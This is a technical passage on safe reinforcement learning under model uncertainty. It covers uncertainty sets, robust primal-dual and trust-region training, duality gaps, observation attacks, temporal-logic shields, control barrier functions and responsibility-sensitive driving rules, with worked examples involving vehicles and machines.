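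A radius of 0.01 therefore represents different amounts of caution under different distances, so engineers can't carry it over from one to another. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the contamination set lies inside the total variation set of the same radius, then calls total variation the less conservative choice. That comparison is wrong, because the worst case over the larger set must be at least as bad.

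The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler distances become infinite if P allows an outcome that P₀ rules out. If the simulator never produces a burst tyre, a set defined by either distance won't include one at any finite radius. Total variation and contamination sets can include burst tyres, but they treat any two different outcomes as equally far apart. Suppose the simulator always stops a car after exactly 20 metres and the real car always takes 20.1. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, just as it would be if the real car took 40 metres.

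The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the error into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the simulated outcomes to match the real ones, or 0.1 metres for this car. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use it to limit how far the real cost can exceed the average cost in a group of simulators:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average Wasserstein distance

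L is the maximum change in expected future cost per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, an average error of one centimetre per step can add 0.99 to the cost, almost ten times the budget in the earlier example.

Engineers can also define the set by a range for each physical parameter, such as friction. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) calls such sets parametric and distinguishes them from sets based on a distance or on moments, such as the mean and variance. A parametric set is usually not rectangular, because one friction value applies to the whole road. It therefore excludes the impossible combinations but makes computation harder.

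### Evidence that reality lies inside the set

The guarantee covers only the dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément gives the basic statistical result as an exercise: if engineers build the set from random data, the worst-case guarantee is at least as likely to hold as the set is to contain the true dynamics. With a 95 per cent confidence set, the limit therefore holds in at least 95 per cent of repetitions of the whole data collection. If the set misses the true dynamics, the policy might exceed its budget for its entire service life.

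*Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects that robust methods require engineers to choose a set in advance, which assumes they already know the form or size of the difference between the simulator and reality. Engineers can get this knowledge from physical measurements, records of the system's behaviour, or both.

**Physical parameter ranges** are the easiest to explain to an outsider. Engineers can measure friction on the roads where a car will drive, and a manufacturer may publish tolerances for its valves and motors. But a range covers only effects that the simulator models. If the simulator has no parameter for play in the steering, widening the friction range may not help. In one test by As and colleagues, a race car's training simulator left out some effects that the test simulator included. Of the four methods compared, only theirs kept the car within its cost limit.

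Engineers can build **confidence sets** without identifying the cause of each error. Grand-Clément describes a set in which each transition probability may differ from its observed frequency by up to ε, with a smaller ε for transitions that appear more often in the data. Such sets need a lot of data when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the budget allows a failure probability of at most 0.00111. If the failure rate in a log is 0.001, the log must contain about 220,000 steps, by a standard approximation, before the upper 95 per cent confidence limit falls below 0.00111. A plant controller on a five-minute cycle would take about two years to record that many steps, about 220 of which would be failures. This calculation assumes that the failure probability is the same everywhere, but a rectangular set needs enough data for each state and action, including actions that the old controller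 seldom took.

*Which Directions Matter?* (2026) discusses conformal prediction, which sets the radius using data that engineers held out from model fitting. They measure the model's error on each held-out case and choose a radius that covers, say, 95 per cent of those errors, with a small correction for sample size. The method doesn't assume a particular error distribution, but it does require future cases to resemble the held-out ones.

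*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a bound on the error between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator by comparing them at points spread over the whole state space. The bound varies with the state and the action. It doesn't cover how far the detailed simulator differs from real driving, which someone still has to show.

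All these sets describe errors in the dynamics. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists three other gaps: in what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, and the reward. Engineers can treat a slow valve as part of the dynamics, but they need a separate analysis for a camera that misses a cyclist.

### Domain randomisation

Most developers who want a robust policy use domain randomisation, which needs no worst-case calculation. They draw new simulator parameters for each run and train the policy across all the runs, as Sisask and colleagues do with friction and steering. The method works with ordinary training software and with many simulators running in parallel.

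The standard version limits the average cost over the random parameters. Suppose the delivery vehicle spends 10 steps in the unsafe zone on dry ground and 100 on ice, and 10 per cent of simulated runs are icy. The average is 19, within the budget of 20, but a vehicle on ice uses five times the budget. One remedy is to optimise for the worst fraction of the simulators, using conditional value at risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) describes an early method, EPOpt, that does this for the reward. Another remedy is to search for difficult conditions instead of drawing them at random. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) reports that researchers in robotics and autonomous driving already train on approximate worst-case parameters and scenarios.

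Neither remedy helps if all the simulators share the same error. In an example by As and colleagues, an action leads to a costly state with probability ½ + ε in every simulator and ½ + 2ε in reality. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the simulated cost is 54.45 for any mix of simulators, which exactly meets the budget, but the real cost is 59.4.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever randomised simulators give widely differing next states for the same action. It was tested on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with training only in simulation. Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR met them on both. With only five trials on the car and ten on the robot, the results provide little evidence about rare failures. The proof also assumes that the real dynamics are close to the simulated ones,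 and that assumption itself needs evidence.

### Sets that are too small or too large

If the set is too small, it doesn't protect the policy against the difference that actually occurs. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this on a simulated hopping robot, using five radii from 1 to 50. A small radius was enough when the test noise was 0.05. When the noise was 0.2, performance was poor with a radius of 1, and raising the radius to 20 or 50 restored most of the lost performance. The researchers chose the noise, so they could match the radius to it, which a car maker can't do before the car is on the road.

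A set that is too large produces overly cautious policies, or leaves no policy that meets the budget, as in the contamination example. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, whereas real hazards, such as ice on a bend, do not form in response to an approaching car. Some methods therefore optimise for only part of the set, which gives up the guarantee for the rest. But caution does not always reduce the reward. SPiDR's race car drove more slowly but earned more reward than the one trained with ordinary domain randomisation, which often overshot its target.

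If no useful policy meets the budget, engineers can shrink the set by measuring the system more closely or by narrowing the operational design domain, for example by excluding icy roads.

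## Training a policy to keep its limits in the worst case

An uncertainty set defines the worst case, but engineers also need an algorithm that finds a good policy for it. The multiplier method for ordinary constrained problems does not work when reward and cost have different worst cases, because it adds them into one score.

### Why one combined score is not enough

Let W_r(π) be the worst-case expected reward of a policy π over the uncertainty set, and W_c(π) its worst-case expected cost. When the dynamics are fixed, expected reward minus λ times expected cost is the expected total of r − λc, so any RL algorithm can maximise it. The robust version is W_r(π) − λW_c(π). Its two worst cases may occur under different dynamics, so it may not be the expected total of any single quantity.

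Suppose the delivery vehicle's uncertainty set contains only two possibilities, and its cost budget is 20:

| Dynamics | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Weak brakes | 90 | 30 | 60 |

With λ = 1, the robust score is 60 − 30 = 30. Subtracting first and then taking the worst case wrongly gives 50, from the weak motor. The cost with a weak motor is only 10, so the multiplier update lowers λ. The weak motor gives the lower combined score for any λ below 1.5, so λ keeps falling to zero and the cost of 30 with weak brakes never affects training.

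Estimating the two worst cases separately fixes this error but leaves another. Wang and colleagues describe two 2020 methods, one by Russel and colleagues and one by Mankowitz and colleagues, that estimate worst-case values and then apply an ordinary policy update. That update treats the worst dynamics as fixed, but changing the policy can change which dynamics are worst, so the new policy may be no better than the old one.

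### Strong duality

For each λ ≥ 0, one can find the policy with the highest score W_r − λ(W_c − d), where d is the budget. The dual value is the lowest of these maximum scores. It is never below the best reward that a policy within budget can guarantee. Under strong duality, the two are equal, so a penalty on cost with a suitable λ can replace the limit.

Ordinary constrained problems have strong duality if some policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). The usual proof uses visitation distributions, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state and action. The set of these distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also the visitation distribution of some policy.

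Wang and colleagues show that this can fail in the worst case. In their example, action a in state 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, and action b leads to state 3 with a reward of 2. States 2 and 3 lead back to state 1 with a reward of 1. With a contamination uncertainty set, the worst dynamics divert a small share of transitions to the state with the lowest future reward. This is state 1 if the policy always picks a, and state 2 (tied with state 3) if it always picks b. A mixture of one third of the always-a visitation distribution and two thirds of the always-b distribution would need diversions to both state 1 and state 2. But under a policy that picks a about a third of the time, state 1 doesn't have the lowest future reward, so no transitions are diverted there.

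This removes the usual proof of strong duality without showing that strong duality fails. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, supply an example in which it does fail. Restated with costs, it describes a machine that is either running or pausing. Each running step earns a reward of 1 and also costs 1, for instance in wear. At each running step, the policy requests a pause with probability x, and the request works with probability q, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A pause lasts one step. With γ = 0.5, the expected discounted number of running steps N satisfies

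N = 1 + 0.5[(1 − xq)N + xq × 0.5N], so N = 1/(0.5 + 0.25xq)

For any given q, reward and cost are the same number. Their worst cases still differ, because the reward is lowest when pauses work most often and the cost is highest when they work least often:

W_r = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875x) and W_c = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625x)

If the budget is 1.9, the policy must request a pause at least 42 per cent of the time, and the best reward it can guarantee is 1.727. The table shows the scores for λ ≈ 2.455, the value that gives the lowest maximum.

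| Pause requests (x) | W_r | W_c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.755 |
| 42 per cent of the time | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 |
| Always (1) | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755, which leaves a gap of about 0.027. No value of λ makes the best policy score highest. At a lower λ, the highest-scoring policy never pauses, which exceeds the budget. At a higher λ, it always requests a pause, which loses 16 per cent of the reward.

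Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, but they calculate it for a limit that no policy can meet. That limit corresponds to a budget of 1 in the machine example, where even constant pause requests leave a worst-case cost of 1.778. Their theorem still holds, since the gap also exists at a budget of 1.9, but 21/22 is not evidence of how large such gaps usually are.

### Restoring duality by choosing a policy for each run

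Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that robust constrained problems do have strong duality. Their result is compatible with the machine example because they draw one deterministic policy at the start of each run and follow it to the end, whereas the policies in the machine example randomise at every step. They define the value of a mixture as the average of each policy's own worst case. Reward and cost are then linear in the mixing probabilities, and strong duality follows from Slater's condition.

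For the machine, the best mixture always requests pauses in 45 per cent of runs and never requests them in the other 55 per cent. Its average worst-case cost is 0.45 × 1.778 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.9, and its guaranteed reward is 1.755, which equals the dual value. Averaging separate worst cases is cautious, because a real machine has the same dynamics whichever policy it draws. But more than half the runs use a policy that exceeds the budget, so the mixture is suitable only if the limit applies to the average over runs.

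Zhang and colleagues turn the problem into a repeated game between a policy and a multiplier:

1. Find the best policy for the current λ.
2. Form a mixture that gives equal weight to every policy found so far.
3. Stop if the remaining gap between upper and lower estimates of the game's value is small enough.
4. Otherwise, update λ with a method whose average result approaches that of the best fixed λ.

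Finding the best policy for a given λ is the difficult part. Ordinary algorithms improve the value estimate and pick the best action separately in each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for general uncertainty sets, no update rule of this kind both allows separate choices and reliably converges to the combined robust value. This rules out a popular family of methods, but not every algorithm.

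The problem can be solved in one special case, where the contamination set has a fail state, such as a crash that ends the run. Once the system enters this state, it can't leave, earns no more reward and violates every constraint. The same dynamics are then worst for both reward and cost, because both worst cases divert transitions to the fail state. The combined score can therefore be used again, and the algorithm can solve an ordinary RL problem with discount factor γ(1 − R), where R is the contaminated share of transitions. The budget still uses the original γ.

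### The robust primal-dual algorithm

Wang and colleagues keep a single policy and adjust its parameters, θ, alongside the multiplier. Each round has three updates.

**Worst-case values.** The algorithm needs W_r and W_c, but its samples come only from the nominal simulator. For a contamination set, it can calculate the missing part. After a step with cost c that ends in state s′, it moves its estimate of expected future cost towards

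c + γ[(1 − R)V_C(s′) + R max V_C],

where the maximum is over all states. The reward update uses a minimum. A maximum has sharp corners, which cause trouble for gradient methods, so the algorithm replaces it with (1/σ) ln Σ exp(σV_C(s)). With n states, the error is at most ln(n)/σ, or about 0.04 for 64 states and σ = 100.

**The multiplier.** The algorithm replaces λ with

λ + η(W_c − d) − ηbλ,

and then limits the result to between 0 and a cap Λ. Here η is a step size and b is a damping factor that shrinks during training. The cap is 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the margin by which some known policy beats the budget in the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.1, it is 2,000.

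The algorithm updates the policy parameters θ in the direction ∇W_r − λ∇W_c, using the new λ. Here ∇W_r and ∇W_c are gradients of the worst-case values, so they include the policy's effect on the worst dynamics.

The damping makes the multiplier act like a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. Under the step sizes in the convergence proof, ηb is 0.95 in round 1 and 0.095 in round 10,000, while the policy's steps shrink faster. The multiplier therefore has time to settle near (W_c − d)/b whenever the policy is over budget, which acts like a penalty of (W_c − d)²/(2b). For the machine, the score under this penalty with b = 0.01 is highest at x ≈ 0.31, where the cost is about 1.925. As b shrinks, this point moves towards the correct answer, 0.42, which a fixed multiplier can't achieve. Ma and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a duality gap does not rule out convergence to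 the best policy.

Wang and colleagues prove that, within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, the algorithm reaches a point where its updates have size at most 2ε. Dividing ε by ten can require 10,000 times as many rounds. Small changes no longer help at such a stationary point, but it may not be the best policy overall. If the multiplier is below its cap there, the policy's worst-case cost exceeds the budget by at most a small multiple of ε. The algorithm smooths the maximum because the proof requires the gradients to change smoothly.

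### Keeping intermediate policies near the limit

A primal-dual method may exceed the budget for much of training. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, try to limit the excess in every round. Their robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) extends Achiam and colleagues' trust-region method:

1. Search the uncertainty set for the dynamics that give the current policy its lowest reward.
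2. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward under those dynamics, without leaving the trust region.
3. Search for the dynamics that give the current policy its highest cost.
4. Among policies whose predicted cost under those dynamics is within budget, choose the one closest to the result of step 2.

The separate final step helps when the current policy is over budget, because a single optimisation constrained by both the budget and the trust region might then have no solution.

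Each search uses gradient descent on the dynamics and returns to the nearest allowed dynamics if a step leaves the set. When states are continuous, Sun and colleagues describe the next-state probabilities with a parametric model, such as a mixture of normal distributions. They have to assume that the search comes within ε of the true worst case.

If the current policy is within budget, they prove that the next one has a worst-case cost of at most

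d + ε + M/(1 − γ) × [3√|A|/(1 − γ)² + 2γε_c/(1 − γ)] × √(δ/2).

|A| is the number of actions, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε_c is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. M, which is at least 1, measures how much the dynamics in the set can change the states that the policy visits. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by more than 420,000, so it rules out even less than Achiam and colleagues' bound. The bound on reward improvement is also negative, so it limits how much reward a round can lose but doesn't promise a gain. Any practical case for RCPO therefore has to come from its experiments.

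### Methods without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues' rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO) avoids prices altogether. It builds on constraint-rectified policy optimisation, which can swing back and forth between improving reward and reducing cost near the limit, without keeping track of the best acceptable policy. RRPO adds a reward target, d₀, and distinguishes three cases:

- If some worst-case cost exceeds its budget by more than a tolerance, change the policy to reduce that cost.
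- If the costs are acceptable but the reward is below d₀ by more than the tolerance, change the policy to increase the reward.
- If costs and reward are all acceptable, save the policy and set d₀ to its reward.

The published pseudocode does not change the policy in the third case. An implementation presumably needs to add a step towards higher reward in that case, since otherwise it would evaluate the same policy again.

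After T rounds, the guaranteed reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best possible, and any excess cost has a bound of the same form. O(·) hides constant factors, and c is the largest total variation distance between any two sets of next-state probabilities that the uncertainty set allows for one state and action. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. Because c grows with the uncertainty set, the guarantee is weaker for larger sets, where robustness matters most. The first version of Ma and colleagues' theorem omitted c, and they added it after a discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof.

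The hidden constants may also be large. One inequality in the proof multiplies a difference between visitation distributions by 2/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 when γ = 0.99. A difference of 0.01 then allows an error of 200, twice the largest possible total reward.

The theorem also assumes that the worst-case value estimates are accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability, even under the worst dynamics for that policy. Starting simulated runs in random states can satisfy the second condition, but doing the same on a real road would require starting some drives in dangerous states, such as a skid.

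Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, also use a reward target. For a target y, the epigraph form asks for the policy that minimises

max(y − W_r, W_c − d),

the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess cost. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget, and the algorithm can try a higher one. If it is positive, the target is too high. A binary search halves the range of possible targets each time, so ten trials narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. For the machine, a target of 1.72 would succeed and one of 1.74 would fail, even though the dual value is 1.755.

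According to Ma and colleagues, the epigraph method needs O(1/ε⁴) rounds to come within ε of the best policy, and it has no error that depends on c. RRPO needs only O(1/ε²) rounds, but its remaining error may be larger than ε. Each RRPO round also needs about 1/ε² samples to estimate the worst-case values, so RRPO needs O(1/ε⁴) samples in total. Whether the smaller number of rounds justifies the permanent error depends mainly on the size of the uncertainty set.

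Engineers can adapt these methods to a limit on peak cost by including the highest cost so far in the state and replacing each step's cost with the amount, if any, by which it exceeds that previous high. Without discounting, these amounts add up to the peak. With γ below 1, a peak late in the run counts for less, so guarantees on the discounted total don't directly limit the peak.

### What the experiments tested

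The test problems are much smaller than driving in traffic or controlling a power grid.

| Method | Test problems | Change in dynamics | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust primal-dual (Wang and colleagues) | Random small problems, frozen lakes of 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 squares, a taxi on a 5 × 5 map, a 40-node chain | Contamination of 0.2 and 0.3 | Met the worst-case limit where the non-robust method failed |
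| RCPO (Sun and colleagues) | A gambling game, a chain, a frozen lake and a simulated robot that gathers objects | Kullback–Leibler set for the small problems, random noise for the robot | Met the limits, with higher reward than non-robust methods on the robot task |
| RRPO (Ma and colleagues) | A 4 × 6 grid, a car climbing a hill and a simulated running robot | Slipping on the grid, 20 per cent stronger gravity for the car | Chose a longer but safer path on the grid and incurred much less cost in the car |
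| Mixed policies (Zhang and colleagues) | A simulated racing car | Changes in power, inertia, braking and steering | Kept the constraints under more of the changes |

Wang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about physical safety, because in several of their problems the constrained quantity is a random number assigned to each state and action, unrelated to any hazard. They also calculate the worst case over the same kind of contamination set used in training, which tests the algorithm but not the choice of set. The older approach of combining robust evaluation with an ordinary policy update also met the limits but earned less reward.

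All three methods met the limit in Sun and colleagues' chain problem, so it was too easy to distinguish them. Only RCPO met the limits in the gambling game and on the frozen lake. The robot test shows that the method can train a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. But random noise is a milder test than the worst dynamics in a set, and a policy can do well on average under noise while failing in a particular combination of conditions.

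Ma and colleagues' grid has a short path beside hazardous squares and a longer path away from them. Training takes place without slipping, and the non-robust method learns the short path. In the hill-climbing task, the car incurs a cost of 1 whenever its speed exceeds 0.06, and gravity rises from 0.0025 in training to 0.003 in the test. Both tasks compare RRPO with a non-robust method, so they support robust training in general rather than RRPO in particular. The running-robot task is more relevant because it compares RRPO with other robust methods. RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method within a limit on energy use, while robust training without a constraint earned the most but broke the limit.

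For the racing car, Zhang and colleagues set limits on driving too slowly and on driving near the edge of the track, and treated going far off the track as the fail state. They compared γ = 0.95 with two lower values, 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination of about 2.6 and 5.3 per cent. The policies trained with lower γ, and so shorter horizons, stayed within the limits under larger changes to the car, and sometimes earned more reward when the steering changed. The results are averages over three random seeds, too few to detect rare failures. A shorter horizon may also have helped for reasons specific to this track.

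### When the observations are wrong

The training methods above protect against errors in the dynamics but assume the policy receives the true state. A faulty sensor or a deliberate attack can make the policy act on a false state.

An observation attack replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ, usually within some maximum distance of s. The policy then chooses its action from π(a | ŝ), while the reward, the cost and the next state still depend on s. A robust constraint requires the expected cost to stay within budget under every allowed attack.

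An attack can make a policy less safe without lowering its reward. The earlier delivery vehicle meets its budget, an average of 20 unsafe steps per run, by taking the fast route (100 points, 60 unsafe steps) in a third of runs and the slow route (70 points, no unsafe steps) in the rest. Suppose it takes the fast route when a parcel is labeled urgent, as one in three is. An attacker who makes every label look urgent raises the average to 60 unsafe steps, three times the budget. The average reward also rises, from 80 to 100, so an operator who monitors only the reward would see an improvement.

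Robust RL without constraints usually trains against attacks that reduce the reward. For this vehicle, the most damaging such attack would hide every urgent label, which lowers the reward to 70 and the cost to zero. Training against it would not protect the policy from the unsafe attack, so safety training needs attacks chosen for their effect on cost. An attack that increases reward can also be a useful test, because policies trained under a tight limit often give up reward to stay safe, and the attack pushes them back towards riskier behaviour.

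Adversarial training exposes the policy to such attacks as it learns. The algorithm first searches for false observations that raise the current policy's cost. It then runs the policy on them, measures the cost from the true states, and updates the policy and the multiplier. The search has to continue throughout training because an attack that works on an early policy may not work on a later one. The search may miss the worst attack, in which case the measured cost is lower than the worst-case cost.

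Persistent attacks are harder to resist than independent errors. Suppose a sensor's distance reading is wrong by half a metre at each step, with the direction chosen at random. Averaging ten readings reduces the typical error to about 0.16 metres. If the reading is half a metre too long every time, averaging doesn't help, and the car follows too closely for the whole journey. A policy trained only against independent errors could learn to rely on averaging and remain vulnerable to a constant error. Training should therefore include errors that last for many steps, and another sensor may be necessary to detect them.

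### The price in reward

A policy that allows for bad dynamics usually gives up some reward when conditions are normal. In the machine example, how much it gives up depends on the uncertainty set. The next table keeps the budget at 1.9 and assumes that pause requests actually work half the time.

| Assumed success rate of pause requests | How often the policy requests a pause | Reward at the true rate | Guaranteed reward |
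|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 21 per cent | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 26 per cent | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 42 per cent | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| 0.15 to 0.85 | 70 per cent | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | No policy meets the budget | – | – |

Allowing for a small amount of uncertainty reduces the reward by about 1 per cent here, and allowing for the widest set in the table that still has a solution reduces it by about 10 per cent. With slightly more uncertainty, no policy is acceptable. Accepting the lower reward gives real protection, because the policy that assumes a rate of exactly 0.5 would have a cost of 1.95 if the true rate were 0.25.

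The published experiments don't provide a general percentage for the reward lost to caution. Wang and colleagues' non-robust policies earned more reward than the robust ones, but they broke the worst-case limit, so the difference includes reward gained by breaking the limit as well as reward lost to caution. In Sun and colleagues' gambling game, RCPO's reward came close to that of a robust method with no constraint. A fair comparison would measure the rewards and constraint values of both policies under normal and changed dynamics.

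## Checking and overriding actions at run time

A policy that keeps its expected cost within budget under every plausible set of dynamics can still choose a dangerous action on a particular journey, because the budget limits only the average. To enforce a limit at every step, engineers can add a shield, a run-time component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could break a safety rule.

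### A policy, a checker and a fallback

In this design, the learned policy proposes an action and a simpler, verifiable component checks it. If the action fails the check, a fallback takes over. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller supervises a complex one. The design appeals to users of RL because a small checker is much easier to prove correct than a large neural network.

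The checker has to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. An action is acceptable only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards, so engineers have to design the checker and the fallback together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) applies this idea to lane changes and intersection crossings, using a safety layer that verifies each high-level action before the car performs it. Wang and Althoff's method instead calculates during the drive which states the car could reach, and uses the result to identify unsafe actions.

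### Shields from temporal-logic rules

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "next" and "until", so engineers can write rules about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as an example. The tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres, and after the inlet valve opens or closes it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. They construct the shield as follows:

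1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that enters an error state when the rule is broken.
2. Write a coarse model of the tank, covering every change in level that could occur.
3. Combine the two into a game. At each step, the environment picks any change the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve.
4. Find the winning region, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
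5. At run time, allow only actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield does not open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill a tank that holds 94. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds.

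A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by correcting unsafe choices. A shield that acts after the policy works with an already trained policy. The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents violations and blocks an action only when, according to the model, that action could lead to one. The proof applies only while the tank behaves as modelled. If a new pump delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102.

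### Shields for uncertain probabilities

The tank shield guards against everything the model allows, however unlikely. This would be too strict for hazards that nobody can rule out, so some shields limit the probability of a violation instead. Earlier versions generally needed exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace these with an uncertainty set and build the shield for the worst case within it. They make three main assumptions:

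- A finite number of abstract states captures everything relevant to the safety rule.
- The true transition probabilities lie within intervals estimated from samples.
- Engineers know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. Without this, no amount of data can rule out a transition that has never occurred.

The intervals are wide when data are scarce. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence that every interval contains the true probability. If a possible transition never occurs in 10 samples, the standard formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.65 for its probability. If it never occurs in 20,000 samples, the upper limit falls to about 0.0005.

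The shield starts with a violation budget p, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule, and updates it after each step. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a budget of 0.05 and can take a shortcut that may lead to a slippery ramp. From the ramp, even the best driving breaks the rule with probability 0.2. If the chance of reaching the ramp is between 0.1 and 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the shield allows the shortcut. If the upper limit is 0.3, the worst-case risk is 0.06, and the vehicle may take the shortcut with probability at most 5/6, provided the alternative is risk-free. A shield that used a single estimate of 0.15 would calculate a risk of 0.03 in both cases.

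Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − p, both during and after training. With 95 per cent confidence, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that the intervals don't contain the true probabilities.

They also bound the reward lost by using the shield. The bound shrinks as the intervals narrow, but it also depends on how long a run can take to reach a violation or permanent safety. Their general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and a minimum-probability term of 0.1, the estimate is already 10¹¹ steps, so the bound is of little use unless the learned probabilities are almost exact.

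The experiments cover two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required probability of safety wherever they could be built, while shields based on single estimates often failed with small or moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that used the exact probabilities.

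These results support the theory but provide little evidence about physical systems. The samples came from the same simulator in which the policies later ran, so the tests did not cover differences between simulation and reality. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds. A policy that breaks the rule in 5 per cent of runs has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 runs without a violation.

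### Control barrier functions

Temporal-logic shields need a finite model, whereas speed and distance vary continuously. A control barrier function h(x) is positive when state x is safely within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the action, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard condition:

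∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the limit, but not at all once h reaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. At each moment, a filter finds the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposes by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to this condition. The filter leaves actions that already satisfy the condition unchanged.

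Suppose a car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. If d is the gap, v the car's speed and w the speed of the vehicle ahead, then h = d − 2v. With u as the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate w − v − 2u, which gives

u ≤ [w − v + α(d − 2v)]/2.

At v = 30 m/s, w = 25 m/s, d = 70 m and α = 0.5 per second, the right side is zero. The filter therefore replaces a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with zero, but allows proposed braking. With α = 0.2, the filter would require braking at 1.5 m/s². A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of adjustment to filters that otherwise typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

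The example also shows how a filter can fail. If the car is exactly two seconds behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the inequality requires braking at 10 m/s². If the brakes can manage only 8 m/s², no available action satisfies it. This h is then not a valid control barrier function for the car, since the definition requires an available action that satisfies the inequality in every state. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts between safety and actuator limits by deriving tests, for linear systems, that identify regions where the filter always has a solution.

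The condition also depends on the assumed dynamics. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to perturbed dynamics. Wabersich and colleagues guarantee safety when disturbances stay within known bounds, but someone still has to establish those bounds for the real car.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances and required responses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no car can rule out every collision, since other vehicles can box it in on a motorway and then hit it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision, under reasonable assumptions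 about other drivers.

For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car accelerates until it responds. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking expected from the front car.

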